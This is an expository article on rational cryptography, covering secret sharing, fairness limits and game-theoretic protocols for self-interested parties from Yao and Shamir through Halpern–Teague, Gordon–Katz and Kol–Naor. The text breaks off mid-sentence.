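# Rational cryptography: protocols for parties who follow their own interests

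## Honest, malicious and rational parties

Rational cryptography is the study of cryptographic protocols whose participants follow their own interests. A protocol gives each party a program that specifies which message to send after each history of messages. Cryptographers have mostly designed protocols for a mix of honest parties, who run the program as written, and malicious parties, who may do anything. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004), Halpern and Teague proposed instead that all parties have preferences and follow the protocol only when doing so serves their interests. The field that grew from this proposal uses game theory to judge solutions to cryptographic problems.

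### Computing without a trusted party

Most of the problems in rational cryptography belong to secure multiparty computation, in which several people each hold a private input and want to compute a function of all the inputs while revealing nothing beyond the result. The standard example is the millionaires' problem, which Yao posed in *Protocols for Secure Computations* in 1982. Two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither wants to disclose anything else about their wealth. If they had a friend they both trusted, each could tell the friend how much they have, and the friend could tell them who is richer. Yao asked whether they could get the same answer without such a friend.

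One of Yao's protocols lets two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their fortunes. Say Alice has $i$ million and Bob has $j$ million, both whole numbers from 1 to 10, and Alice has published an encryption function that only she can reverse. Bob picks a large random number $x$, encrypts it to get $k$, and sends Alice $k-j+1$. Alice decrypts that number and the nine that follow it. The $j$-th result is $x$, but she does not know $j$, and all ten results look equally random to her. She reduces them modulo a prime, leaves the first $i$ remainders alone, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the prime and the list. Bob looks only at the $j$-th entry. If it equals $x$ modulo the prime, then $j$ is at most $i$ and Alice is at least as rich as Bob; if it is off by one, Bob is richer. The other nine entries are useless to Bob because he cannot tell which of them Alice has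 shifted. Bob then tells Alice the answer.

Bob might lie in that last step. Yao proved that more elaborate protocols can reduce the chance of successful cheating below any chosen level, except that no protocol can stop Alice from behaving as if her fortune were some other number.

The modern definition of security allows for that exception. *Cryptography and Game Theory*, a survey chapter by Dodis and Rabin, compares the real world, where the parties have only their messages, with an ideal world, where every party privately gives its input to an incorruptible trusted party, who computes the function and returns the outputs. A protocol is secure if, for every attacker who controls some of the parties in the real world, there is an attacker controlling the same parties in the ideal world who produces indistinguishable results. These results include both what the attacker ends up with and what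 the honest parties output. For efficient attackers, "indistinguishable" means that no efficient test can tell the two cases apart except with negligible probability, which shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter (the number that sets key length). In a sealed-bid auction where the trusted party would announce the winner and the winning bid, a secure protocol may reveal those two facts and nothing more about the losing bids. A party could also give the trusted party a false bid, so the definition does not count false bidding as a breach.

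### Shamir's secret sharing

Many of these protocols build on a technique from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979). The paper begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's technique uses a polynomial instead, so each scientist needs only one number.

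Take a smaller case. A dealer wants to split the secret 9 among four people so that any three can recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 13, meaning that only the remainder after division by 13 counts. The dealer picks a random polynomial of degree two whose constant term is the secret, say

$$q(x) = 9 + 4x + x^2,$$

and gives party 1 the value $q(1)=1$, party 2 the value $q(2)=8$, party 3 the value $q(3)=4$ and party 4 the value $q(4)=2$. These values are the shares. Three points fix a polynomial of degree two, so any three people can work out $q(0)$, which is the secret. For parties 1, 2 and 3 the calculation comes down to

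$$q(0) = 3q(1) - 3q(2) + q(3) = 3 - 24 + 4 = -17 \equiv 9 \pmod{13}.$$

If only parties 1 and 2 pool their shares, they learn that the secret equals 5 plus party 3's share. That share is equally likely to be any of the thirteen possible numbers, so the secret is too, and the two parties know no more about it than they would with no shares.

Parties can also compute on shares without revealing them. If everyone holds a share of $a$ and a share of $b$, each person can add their two numbers to get a share of $a+b$, because the sum of two polynomials is again a polynomial of the right degree. They can also multiply, though this takes extra messages. The parties can therefore share their inputs and carry out the whole computation on shares, ending up with shares of only the output. They then broadcast these shares, and everyone reconstructs the result.

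An honest party broadcasts its share when the secret is to be reconstructed, because "honest" means following the protocol. Shamir recommended threshold schemes for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but his scheme gives such people no particular reason to reveal their shares. Halpern and Teague addressed this problem.

### What the standard model promises, and what it takes for granted

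Cryptographers distinguish several degrees of misbehaviour. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies everything it sees. A fail-stop party also follows the protocol but may quit early. A malicious party, which distributed-systems researchers call Byzantine, may deviate from the protocol in any way and coordinate with other malicious parties.

The strong guarantees against malicious parties depend on how many of the parties are malicious. Dodis and Rabin collect results showing that the parties can compute any function securely, with every honest party receiving its output, if fewer than half are malicious, the channels are private, a broadcast channel exists and the usual hardness assumptions hold. Against an attacker with unlimited computing power and without the broadcast channel, the limit drops to fewer than a third. If half or more may be malicious, the general guarantee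 covers only privacy and correctness. Honest parties never accept a wrong output, but they may get no output while the attacker gets one. Cryptographers call this security with abort, and De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, an overview and benchmark of current protocols, that most protocols offer it. They also describe the overhead that malicious security adds. In one classic construction, every party must attach to each message a proof that it computed the message as prescribed. They name overhead, especially in the malicious setting, as one of two practical reasons why few real applications use multiparty computation.

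In return, the designer does not have to guess at motives, because the proof holds whether the malicious parties want money, revenge or nothing intelligible. But the number of honest parties is still an assumption about how people will behave. In *Pseudo-Equilibria*, Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of assumption that security proofs rely on. Assumptions about the state of the world, such as the difficulty of a mathematical problem, hold or fail whatever the parties want. Behavioural assumptions, such as an honest majority, concern what game theory is meant to predict, so an analyst who takes them as given has assumed part of the answer.

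### Cleve's theorem

Nobody can drop the honest majority and keep everything else. The property that goes is fairness, which requires that if one party learns the output, the others learn it too. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages for $r$ rounds, after which each outputs a bit. Suppose that their bits agree with probability at least $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ when both behave. Then one of the parties has an efficient way of cheating that biases the other's bit by at least

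$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4r+1}.$$

If the two parties always agree, $\varepsilon$ is one half, and a protocol of a hundred rounds leaves a bias of at least 1/802. This is small but not negligible in the technical sense, because an efficient protocol can have only polynomially many rounds.

The proof considers each party's default bit, which is the bit it would output if the other party stopped sending messages at a given point. The two default bits are independent before the first message, but by the end they agree more often than independent bits would. This agreement builds up over the protocol, and because the parties speak in turn, one of them can tell which way the coin is likely to land one message before the other can. Cleve's cheater follows the protocol honestly up to some round and computes its default bit. If that is the bit it wants, it sends one more message and then quits; otherwise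 it quits immediately. Cleve listed $4r+1$ cheaters, all of which send only honest messages until they quit, and showed that their average bias reaches the bound, so at least one of them must reach it. The result extends to larger groups in which half the members may be faulty, because two parties can each simulate half of the group.

It follows that no method can give two parties fairness for every function. If they could compute the exclusive-or of two bits fairly, each could put in a random bit and they would have a fair coin. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that the functions AND and OR do have completely fair protocols, as does the millionaires' problem when the range of possible fortunes is small. For about twenty years, cryptographers had taken the lack of a general method to mean that two parties could compute nothing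 interesting with complete fairness.

Their protocol for the millionaires has one round for each possible fortune. Alice learns the answer in the round that matches her fortune $i$, and Bob in the round that matches his fortune $j$. If Alice quits in round $k$ before Bob has his answer, Bob pretends that her fortune is $k$ and works out the answer alone. If she quits before round $i$, she has learned nothing. If she quits in round $i$ or later, Bob's fortune is at least $k$, which is at least $i$, so "Alice is not richer" is correct for both the pretended fortune and the real one. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) later examined exactly which functions allow this.

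Cleve's cheater quits because the definition of security requires the designer to consider a party who quits. Whether a person with ordinary interests would also quit depends on what they would gain by it, and analyzing that requires a theory of preferences.

### Utility, equilibrium and domination

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function $u_i$ for each player $i$, which assigns to every outcome a number measuring how much that player wants it. A strategy is a plan for choosing actions, possibly at random. In a game with several rounds, a strategy specifies how to choose a move after each history, just as one party's part in a protocol does. We can therefore treat a protocol as a recommended strategy for each player, and any way of breaking the protocol as another strategy. A rational party picks a strategy that maximizes its expected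 utility.

A set of strategies $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium if no single player gains by deviating while the others keep to theirs. In symbols,

$$u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) \le u_i(\sigma)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $\sigma_i'$, where $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$.

Nash equilibrium is a weak requirement. A player's strategy only has to be no worse than the alternatives when everyone else follows the protocol. A stricter analyst also rules out weakly dominated strategies, those for which some alternative is never worse, whatever the others do, and is better in at least one case. Removing these leaves a smaller game in which other strategies may be dominated, so the analyst repeats the step until no dominated strategies remain. This process is called iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. Halpern and Teague required a protocol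 to be a Nash equilibrium that survives it. They also required the analyst to remove all the dominated strategies at every step, because otherwise the strategies that survive can depend on which ones the analyst chooses to remove.

Deletion sounds like plain prudence, but it can lead somewhere nobody wants to go. Katz, in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, a survey from 2008, gives this game, where the first number in each cell is the row player's utility and the second is the column player's:

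| | C′ | D′ |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

The pair (C, C′) is a Nash equilibrium, and it gives both players their highest possible payoff, 10. But D weakly dominates C: the row player earns 10 with either strategy against C′, and against D′ earns 2 with D and only 1 with C. The row player therefore eliminates C. The column player, now certain to face D, plays D′ to earn 2 rather than 0. Both players end up with 2 instead of 10 because the row player guarded against a small loss and the column player responded to that choice.

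No rational player would choose an action that is always strictly worse than another, but Katz thinks the case against weakly dominated actions is less clear. Katz adds that every refinement of Nash equilibrium seems to give a counterintuitive answer in some game.

### Why neither model is stronger

Replacing honest and malicious parties with rational ones makes the designer's job harder in one respect and easier in another, and Katz calls the two viewpoints "incomparable". It is harder because the designer can no longer rely on anyone to follow the protocol. Even the majority who are assumed honest in the standard model will skip a step whenever skipping benefits them. Psomas and colleagues construct a blockchain game in which the protocol's security depends on an honest majority, but following the protocol is not stable among rational players.

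Designing a protocol for rational parties is easier than designing one for malicious parties because the designer can ignore any attack that hurts the attacker. For example, a two-party protocol might make anyone who quits early forfeit a deposit. If the deposit is worth more to each party than anything they could gain by quitting, rational parties will finish the protocol. A malicious party can still quit, lose the deposit and leave the other side without an output, and the rational analysis does not rule this out.

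Dodis and Rabin call the cryptographic and rational settings "somewhat incomparable", but add that the cryptographic requirement is the stronger one for plain Nash equilibrium. The check for a plain Nash equilibrium assumes that all the other players follow the protocol. If a protocol withstands one malicious party and still delivers everyone's output, a lone selfish deviator can therefore gain at most a negligible amount more than they could by misbehaving towards the trusted party. The rational setting becomes harder when the designer asks for more than a plain Nash equilibrium, for instance that the recommended strategies survive iterated deletion.

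Some designers now analyze a protocol under both Byzantine and rational assumptions. *Calyx* (2025) is a private payment protocol that processes transactions outside a blockchain and lets observers challenge bad ones. The Byzantine half of its security analysis assumes at least one honest operator and one honest verifier, while the rational half assumes that all participants deviate only if they benefit. The rational half leaves out money from outside the system. Someone who has bet on a currency's collapse may profit from an attack that would otherwise ruin them, and the analysis treats proving economic security against unlimited bets of this kind as infeasible.

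Research joining cryptography and game theory runs in two directions, which Katz's survey covers separately. One applies cryptography to games. Players can sometimes reach better outcomes with a mediator, a trusted outsider who gives each of them private advice, and cryptographers ask when the players could replace the mediator with a protocol they run among themselves. The other applies game theory to cryptography. Researchers take tasks that cryptographers already knew how to do with honest parties and ask which ones selfish parties would complete. Halpern and Teague started with the step in Shamir's scheme where the shareholders are supposed to broadcast their shares.

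## Secret sharing among selfish players

Halpern and Teague assume three things about the players who hold the shares. A player's utility depends only on who ends up knowing the secret. Every player would rather know the secret than not, whatever the others know. Beyond that, every player prefers that fewer of the others know it. Rival firms that each hold a share of a valuable formula might have preferences like these. Halpern and Teague leave open how strong the preferences are, and a player may mind one rival learning the secret more than another.

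The dealer signs every share, so a player can't pass off a false one and can only send their share or keep quiet. All players broadcast at the same moment, so each has to choose before seeing what the others do. Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, point out that if players could watch the others first, everyone would wait and nobody would send anything.

### Why nobody sends a share

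Take the earlier example, in which a dealer splits the number 9 among four people so that any three can recover it. Call the four Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. When the time comes to reconstruct the secret, Alice has to decide whether to broadcast her share without knowing who else will. Up to a change of names, there are four possibilities:

| Others who broadcast | Who learns the secret if Alice broadcasts | Who learns it if Alice stays silent |
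|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Bob | Carol and Dave | Nobody |
| Bob and Carol | Everyone | Alice and Dave |
| Bob, Carol and Dave | Everyone | Everyone |

Alice never does better by broadcasting. If only Bob broadcasts, adding her share lets Carol and Dave learn the secret, since each can use their own share as the third, but she gains nothing. If Bob and Carol broadcast, she learns the secret either way, and staying silent keeps Bob and Carol from learning it. Silence therefore weakly dominates broadcasting. The same is true for Bob, Carol and Dave, and if all four reason like this, nobody learns the secret.

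Broadcasting by all four is still a Nash equilibrium, because when the other three broadcast, one person's silence changes nothing. This is why Halpern and Teague wanted more than a Nash equilibrium. Even this weak equilibrium requires a spare share. Suppose Dave is away and the other three need every share they have. If Bob and Carol broadcast, Alice can now be the only one to learn the secret by staying silent, so broadcasting is not even a Nash equilibrium, as Gordon and Katz observe.

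### Why a known last round ruins everything

The players might try to spread the exchange over several rounds, so that they can punish anyone who holds back. Halpern and Teague proved that this fails whenever everyone knows an upper limit on the number of rounds. In the last possible round, nobody sends a share, because sending one can only help the others and withholding it can no longer be punished. That makes the round before it effectively the last, so nobody sends a share then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists know this argument from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each gain by betraying the other although both would be better off if neither did. Rational players who know how many times they will play betray each other every time.

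The full proof is harder than this sketch because a strategy that dominates another, and the opponents' strategies against which it does better, must have survived the earlier rounds of deletion. Halpern and Teague worked out almost completely which strategies are deleted and when. Some of the surviving behaviour is rather unpleasant. For instance, a player who can prove to the others that only one person still lacks the secret should do so, so that none of them helps that person by mistake.

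Halpern and Teague prove that no protocol with a known time limit can both survive iterated deletion and let anyone learn the secret. The broadcast by all four people above is a Nash equilibrium that takes one round, so Psomas and colleagues overstate the theorem when they describe it as ruling out every Nash equilibrium with a fixed number of rounds. Halpern and Teague note that the theorem does not hold for some other refinements of Nash equilibrium. It still covers much existing work, because the standard protocols for multiparty computation all have a known time limit.

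### Three players and their coins

The players may avoid the problem of a known ending if they can't tell which round will be the last. Halpern and Teague start with a simple version for three players who need all three shares. Each player tosses a coin in private and broadcasts their share if the coin lands heads. Everyone then has to reveal their coin. If someone tossed heads and sent nothing, the others stop for good. Otherwise, the dealer issues fresh shares and the players try again, until all three toss heads.

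A player who tosses heads and withholds their share gets the secret alone only if both other players also tossed heads, which has a one in four chance with fair coins. The rest of the time, the cheater learns nothing and the others stop playing.

But if exactly two players toss heads, the third receives two shares, combines them with their own, and learns the secret without breaking any rule. That player then has no reason to continue, so the other two never learn the secret.

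Halpern and Teague fix this by having Alice, Bob and Carol each choose a bit that is 1 with probability $\alpha$. The players jointly compute the exclusive-or of the three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A player broadcasts their share only if both the exclusive-or and their own bit are 1. When the exclusive-or is 1, either all three bits are 1 or exactly one is, so either all three players broadcast or only one does. A single broadcast share gives nobody the secret.

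The players can compute the exclusive-or without showing each other their bits. Carol splits her bit into two random-looking bits whose exclusive-or is her bit. She sends one to Alice and the other to Bob. Bob takes the exclusive-or of the one he received and his own bit, and sends the result to Alice. Alice combines that with the bit she got from Carol, which gives her the exclusive-or of Bob's and Carol's bits but neither bit by itself. She then combines this with her own bit to get the exclusive-or of all three. Bob and Carol get it the same way, with the roles rotated.

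Suppose now that Alice's bit and the exclusive-or are both 1, so she is supposed to broadcast. She knows that Bob's and Carol's bits are equal, but they could both be 1 or both be 0. If they are both 1, she can withhold her share and be the only one to learn the secret. If they are both 0, neither of them is going to send anything. They will see an exclusive-or of 1 and no shares, realize that someone has cheated, and stop. The probability that withholding works is

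$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ this is $0.04/(0.04+0.64)$, or about 6%. If learning nothing is worth 0 to Alice, she should take the gamble only if having the secret alone is worth more than 17 times as much to her as sharing it.

Cheating earlier does not improve her odds. If she refuses to send a bit, the others stop. Lying about her own bit is the same as having tossed a different coin, which does not affect Bob's and Carol's coins. Passing on a wrong bit may end the protocol, but it will not get her the secret.

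The drawback is that the protocol is slow. All three bits are 1 with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$, so honest players need 125 iterations on average, or 625 rounds at Halpern and Teague's count of five rounds per iteration. In about 38% of iterations, a single player broadcasts a share to no effect. Because of these broadcasts, the dealer has to issue fresh shares every time. Otherwise, Carol could combine a share that Alice sent in one iteration with one that Bob sent in another.

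A smaller $\alpha$ makes cheating less tempting but lengthens the wait. In Halpern and Teague's model, utility depends only on who learns the secret, not on how long it takes, so a small enough $\alpha$ always works. Choosing it requires some knowledge of the players' utilities. Players who mind waiting would require a different analysis.

The protocol also cannot have any limit on the number of iterations. Psomas and colleagues study the version with $\alpha = 1/3$, which takes 27 iterations on average. The chance that honest players are still going after 1,000 iterations is $(26/27)^{1000}$, or less than one in ten quadrillion. But if the players agree to stop after 1,000 iterations, following the protocol is no longer a Nash equilibrium. A player due to broadcast in the last iteration loses nothing by withholding, since the game is about to end anyway. Psomas and colleagues find this counterintuitive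 and propose a weaker equilibrium concept that ignores such unlikely events.

For more than three players, Halpern and Teague divide the players into three groups. Each group's leader collects shares from its members, and the leaders play the three-player game on everyone's behalf. Gordon and Katz noticed that this creates a second equilibrium that the other members would not like, in which the three leaders pool their collected shares and reconstruct the secret among themselves.

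### Real shares and fake ones

Gordon and Katz eliminated the groups and the coins by having the dealer supply the uncertainty. In their protocol everyone is supposed to broadcast in every iteration, but the dealer usually hands out shares of a fake secret, which the players must be able to recognize as fake once they reconstruct it. For example, if everyone knows that the secret is a number from 0 to 9 and the arithmetic is again modulo 13, the dealer can use 10, 11 and 12 as fakes.

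In each iteration the dealer issues shares of the real secret with probability $\beta$ and shares of a fake otherwise. The players broadcast their shares simultaneously and work out the number. If it is between 0 and 9, they have the secret and stop. If it is 10, 11 or 12, they go on to the next iteration. If a player fails to broadcast and the others cannot recover the secret without that share, the others never broadcast again.

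This works even for two players. Two points fix a straight line, so the dealer can share the secret 9 with the line $q(x) = 9 + 4x$, working modulo 13, which gives Alice $q(1) = 0$ and Bob $q(2) = 4$. To share the fake 11, the dealer might use $q(x) = 11 + 2x$, which gives Alice 0 and Bob 2. Alice's share is the same in both cases, so she cannot tell from it whether the secret is real.

Let $U^+$ be Alice's utility if she alone learns the secret, $U$ her utility if both players learn it, and $U^-$ her utility if neither does. If she follows the protocol she gets $U$, because the dealer will issue real shares sooner or later. If she withholds her share while Bob sends his, she gets $U^+$ with probability $\beta$. With probability $1-\beta$ she has only uncovered a fake, and since Bob will send nothing more, she is left with $U^-$. She therefore does better by following the protocol if

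$$U > \beta U^+ + (1-\beta)U^-, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta < \frac{U-U^-}{U^+-U^-}.$$

Alice faces the same gamble in every iteration, because earlier fakes tell her nothing about what the dealer will do next.

If the three utilities are 5, 3 and 0, the condition becomes $3 > 5\beta$, so $\beta$ must be below 0.6. With $\beta = 0.5$, the protocol takes two iterations on average. If the utilities are 100, 1 and 0, so that most of the secret's value lies in being the only one to know it, $\beta$ must be below 0.01 and the protocol takes more than 100 iterations on average. Halpern and Teague's three-player protocol would take longer in both cases, because all three coins have to come up 1 in the same iteration. Even with the largest $\alpha$ that still deters cheating, it would take an average of about six iterations with the first set of utilities and more than 1,300 with the second.

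Gordon and Katz also proved that their protocol survives iterated deletion. Once Alice knows the secret, she should stop broadcasting. They show that before then, no strategy dominates any other. If two of her strategies first differ in some iteration, one has her broadcast there and the other has her withhold. Broadcasting is better against a Bob who follows the protocol and punishes silence, while withholding is better against a Bob who stays silent in that iteration and afterwards cooperates only if Alice was silent too. The definition of weak domination takes such strategies into account, even though it is hard to see why Bob would use them. Katz later wrote that surviving iterated deletion is difficult to work with and does not capture intuition very well.

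### The dispute over two players

Halpern and Teague had claimed that two players could never reconstruct a secret in this way, even with no time limit. Their own coin protocol certainly cannot work for two, because if Alice knows her own bit and the exclusive-or of both bits, she can work out Bob's bit and therefore whether he is about to broadcast.

Their claim also covered every other protocol. They argued that iterated deletion removes any strategy in which one of the two players sends the other a share. If all the shares are real, sending one reveals the secret to the recipient, who then needs nothing more from the sender.

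Gordon and Katz thought the proof was correct, but Halpern and Teague had assumed that the dealer issues only valid shares, which their model does not require. If the dealer also issues fake shares, Alice can send Bob a share that probably won't give him the secret but keeps him playing.

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, including Halpern, independently found the same mistake in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006). They explained that the proof works only if a player who sends a useful share must realize that it is useful. In their protocol, the players agree beforehand that the secret is not zero, then use a sharing of zero as the fake. Their correction affects only the claim about two players. The theorem about known time limits still stands, and neither of the new protocols has such a limit. In a third paper from the same period, *Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party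 Computation*, Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos considered groups in which some players are rational and others behave arbitrarily. According to Gordon and Katz, all three papers rely on essentially the same techniques.

*Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, by Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, describes the idea behind most of this work. The players go through a series of fake iterations followed by a single real one, and nobody can tell in advance whether the next iteration is real. A player gains by quitting only in the real iteration. Anyone who quits earlier loses the secret, so the designer makes the real iteration rare enough that players expect to do worse by quitting than by continuing. In Halpern and Teague's protocol, which uses coin tosses, the shares are always genuine, but Alice does not know whether the others will send theirs. In Gordon and Katz's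 protocol, she expects Bob to send his share but does not know whether it will help reveal the real secret.

### Doing without the dealer

So far the dealer has had to come back at the start of every iteration. Gordon and Katz admit that this calls the purpose of the scheme into question, since people normally share a secret so that they can recover it later without the dealer. They instead have the players run a secure computation that does the dealer's job.

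The dealer now appears only once, to give each player a signed share of the real secret. The players never broadcast these shares, but enter them into a secure computation at the start of each iteration. The computation checks the signatures and reconstructs the secret without showing it to anyone. With probability $\beta$ it then produces fresh shares of the secret, and otherwise fresh shares of a fake. It signs each new share along with the iteration number, so that nobody can alter a share or resend an old one. Each player receives one new share and broadcasts it as before. If anyone disrupts the computation, the others stop cooperating.

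Cleve's theorem implies that when there are only two players, one may get the output of a secure computation and quit before the other gets it. This does no harm here, because the output is a single share, which reveals neither the secret nor whether the iteration is real. If Alice quits as soon as she has her share, she loses her chance of getting Bob's.

Someone also has to choose at random between real and fake shares. Abraham and colleagues let every player contribute a random string. The computation takes the exclusive-or of all the strings and issues real shares if the result, read as a number, is below a threshold. One randomly chosen string is enough to make the result random, so no player can steer it through their own choice of string.

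If the secure computation relies on cryptography that a player might break with tiny probability, the protocol may not be an exact equilibrium. In that case, Abraham and colleagues accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Gordon and Katz suggest limiting the players' computing time and adjusting the analysis, but leave the details to later work.

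Running a general secure computation in every iteration is inefficient, especially when $\beta$ is small. Fuchsbauer and colleagues avoid it by having the dealer secretly choose the number of the real iteration at the start. The dealer gives Alice and Bob each a secret key to a function whose outputs look random to the other player, who can still check that they are correct. Alice also receives the secret masked with Bob's output for the real iteration, and Bob receives it masked with Alice's. In iteration $i$, they exchange their outputs for the number $i$. Only the outputs for the real iteration remove the masks. The players also need a signal that they have reached the real iteration, and when the signal should come depends on whether they can broadcast at the same time.

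## What the designer must know and which channels the players need

Nearly all of these protocols assume simultaneous broadcast. They also assume that the designer knows how much each player wants the secret and how much each wants to be the only one who has it.

### Guessing what the players want

In Gordon and Katz's protocol, the designer needs at least a rough idea of the players' utilities to set $\beta$, the probability that an iteration is real. Suppose the designer chooses $\beta = 0.5$, believing that Alice's utilities are 5, 3 and 0, as in the earlier example. If they are actually 100, 1 and 0, she can expect 50 from withholding her share in the first iteration, while following the protocol gives her 1. Even a much smaller $\beta$ fails if Alice values learning the secret alone more than the designer allowed for. Asharov and Lindell, in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational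 Secret Sharing* (2011), call the assumption that the designer knows the utilities "very problematic", because people's utilities are not public knowledge.

The designer of a two-player protocol for exchanging a secret provably needs to know something about the players' utilities. Kol and Naor sketch a simple reason in *Games For Exchanging Information* (2008). Suppose a protocol takes 100 rounds on average, whatever the players' utilities are. It then finishes within 200 rounds at least half the time. If Alice picks one of the first 200 rounds at random and goes silent in it, she has at least a 1 in 400 chance of picking the last round, where she receives Bob's final message and he does not get hers. If having the secret alone is worth more than 400 times as much to her as sharing it, and learning nothing is worth 0, she does better on average by going silent than by following the protocol.

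For three or more players, Asharov and Lindell constructed a single protocol that works for all polynomial utility functions, meaning that no payoff grows faster than a polynomial in the security parameter. The expected number of rounds is constant. More players help because a lone cheater can no longer keep the others from learning the secret. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol need all three of their shares to recover a secret. The secure computation that replaces the dealer can issue new shares, any two of which are enough, and make them real or fake with equal probability. If Alice withholds a real share, Bob and Carol recover the secret anyway. If she withholds a fake one, they notice and stop, and she never learns the secret. Withholding therefore earns her $\tfrac12 U + \tfrac12 U^-$, which is always less than $U$ and doesn't depend on $U^+$, her payoff for knowing the secret alone. This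 protects Carol only if Alice and Bob are not working together, since they could combine their two shares and leave her out.

### Waiting for the other side

Gordon and Katz's fake secrets do not work on an ordinary channel, where messages arrive one after another. If Alice sends her share first, Bob can check whether the secret is real before he replies, and stop if it is. He risks nothing, so no choice of $\beta$ deters him, and Alice has no reason to go first.

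Halpern and Teague had conjectured that practical protocols need simultaneous moves. In *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, Desmedt and Slinko (2019) proved a version of this for players who take turns disclosing shares in a game that ends as soon as anyone learns the secret. The last player to move lets someone else learn the secret but receives no information in return and does not learn it, so they would rather disclose nothing. This result depends on the game ending at that moment, and a protocol might still work if the player who has just received the secret does not realize it yet.

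### The revelation point

Even simultaneous broadcast is not always enough. Kol and Naor consider a dealer who hands out shares once and then leaves, and players who can communicate only by public broadcast. They define a revelation point as a moment when some player may not yet know the secret, but everyone is certain to know it after the next round of messages. The players can all recognize this moment because it depends only on what they have said in public. Each player then expects to learn the secret from the others' next messages and has no reason to put anything useful in their own, but if they all reason this way, nobody learns anything.

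Kol and Naor proved that if the number of possible shares is finite and players leave as soon as they know the secret, every Nash equilibrium protocol has a revelation point. For two players, Alice and Bob, the proof first shows that for each combination of shares, the next round either always reveals the secret or never does, even though they may choose their messages at random. Suppose some of the possible messages would reveal the secret and others would not. Then Alice might happen to send an uninformative message while Bob sent an informative one. She would learn the secret and leave without him, although the protocol is supposed to inform them both.

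For any given combination of shares, the conversation reaches a round in which it would reveal the secret. If that round would also reveal the secret for every other combination still possible, the players have reached a revelation point. Otherwise the conversation may continue, and if it does, everyone can rule out that combination. The same reasoning applies to the combinations that remain. Since there are only finitely many, some path through the conversation must lead to a revelation point.

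So two players who each want to exclude the other have no exact Nash equilibrium in this setting. Larger groups have no equilibrium in which every deviation makes the deviator worse off. The earlier protocols avoid the theorem in different ways. In Gordon and Katz's first protocol, the dealer keeps returning and hides which iteration is real. Halpern and Teague's three coin-tossers also have private channels. Protocols that replace the dealer with cryptography achieve only an approximate equilibrium, among players with limited computing power.

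### Shares of unpredictable length

Kol and Naor got around their own theorem by letting shares be arbitrarily long. For two players, the dealer writes a list of possible secrets with the real one somewhere in it. One player gets the whole list, and the other gets only the entries before the real secret. If the secret is 9, Alice might receive 3, 7, 0, 5, 9, 2, 6 and Bob 3, 7, 0, 5. Neither knows whose list is longer. In each iteration they broadcast their next entries at the same time. In the fifth iteration Alice sends 9 and Bob has nothing left to send, so both know the secret is 9.

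This version has a flaw. As soon as Bob's list runs out, he knows that the fifth iteration is the real one, and he could send a made-up entry in the hope that it matches Alice's and she carries on. Kol and Naor therefore split each iteration into a random number of stages, and the players broadcast only in the last stage. Each player's list gives the number of stages for the iterations it covers. Neither player can tell in advance when the secret will come out, because Bob doesn't know how many stages the fifth iteration has, and Alice, who does, doesn't know that it is the real one.

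The dealer also masks the entries with random numbers, and the players remove these masks one iteration at a time. Without the masks, Alice might see that most of her list is the same number and guess that this is the secret. Authentication tags let each player check that the other's entries are genuine.

The dealer draws the position of the real secret, the number of extra entries and the number of stages from geometric distributions with parameter $\beta$, so none of them has a maximum. The expected number of rounds is $1/\beta^2$. With ten equally likely secrets and utilities of 5, 3 and 0, $\beta$ can be $1/7$ by the reasoning in Kol and Naor's proof. Two players then need 49 rounds on average, compared with about two iterations in Gordon and Katz's protocol with a returning dealer. But Kol and Naor's scheme needs no returning dealer or cryptographic assumptions, and following it is strictly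 better than deviating. It works as long as the players want the secret themselves, whether or not they also want to exclude each other. A player with the short list and one with a long list can find the secret early if they collude.

Kol and Naor showed that on an ordinary channel, two players who want to exclude each other have no exact equilibrium, even with shares of unlimited length. One player always learns the secret first, and that player might have fooled the other by pretending to hold a different share. Kol and Naor therefore settled for an approximate equilibrium. The players speak in a random order that changes with each iteration, and whoever speaks last in the real iteration gets the short list. If Bob has the short list, he hears Alice's entry, learns the secret and is supposed to stay silent. To keep Alice from realizing that this was the real iteration, he would have to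 forge an entry with a valid tag. His chance of success shrinks exponentially with the length of the tag.

Kol and Naor also present a cryptographic protocol in *Cryptography and Game Theory: Designing Protocols for Exchanging Information* (2008). On an ordinary channel, the protocol's expected length grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. This is tolerable for a yes-or-no answer but impractical for a 128-bit key, which has 2^128 possible values.

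### Learning the secret one round late

Fuchsbauer and colleagues' protocol works over an ordinary channel because it delays the signal that an iteration was real until the next iteration. As before, the players exchange the outputs that unmask the secret, along with a second output that serves as the signal. Suppose iteration 6 is real and Bob always sends first. When his sixth message arrives, Alice can unmask the secret, but she can't tell it from the random values she got in the first five iterations. She sends her sixth message, which lets Bob unmask the secret too. Alice learns from the signal in Bob's seventh message that the sixth value was right, but Bob already has it, so she gains nothing by quitting.

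If she quits earlier, she has to hope that the current iteration is the real one. Otherwise she can only guess. Let $U_{\text{random}}$ be her expected utility from a blind guess when Bob does not learn the secret. She has no reason to quit early if

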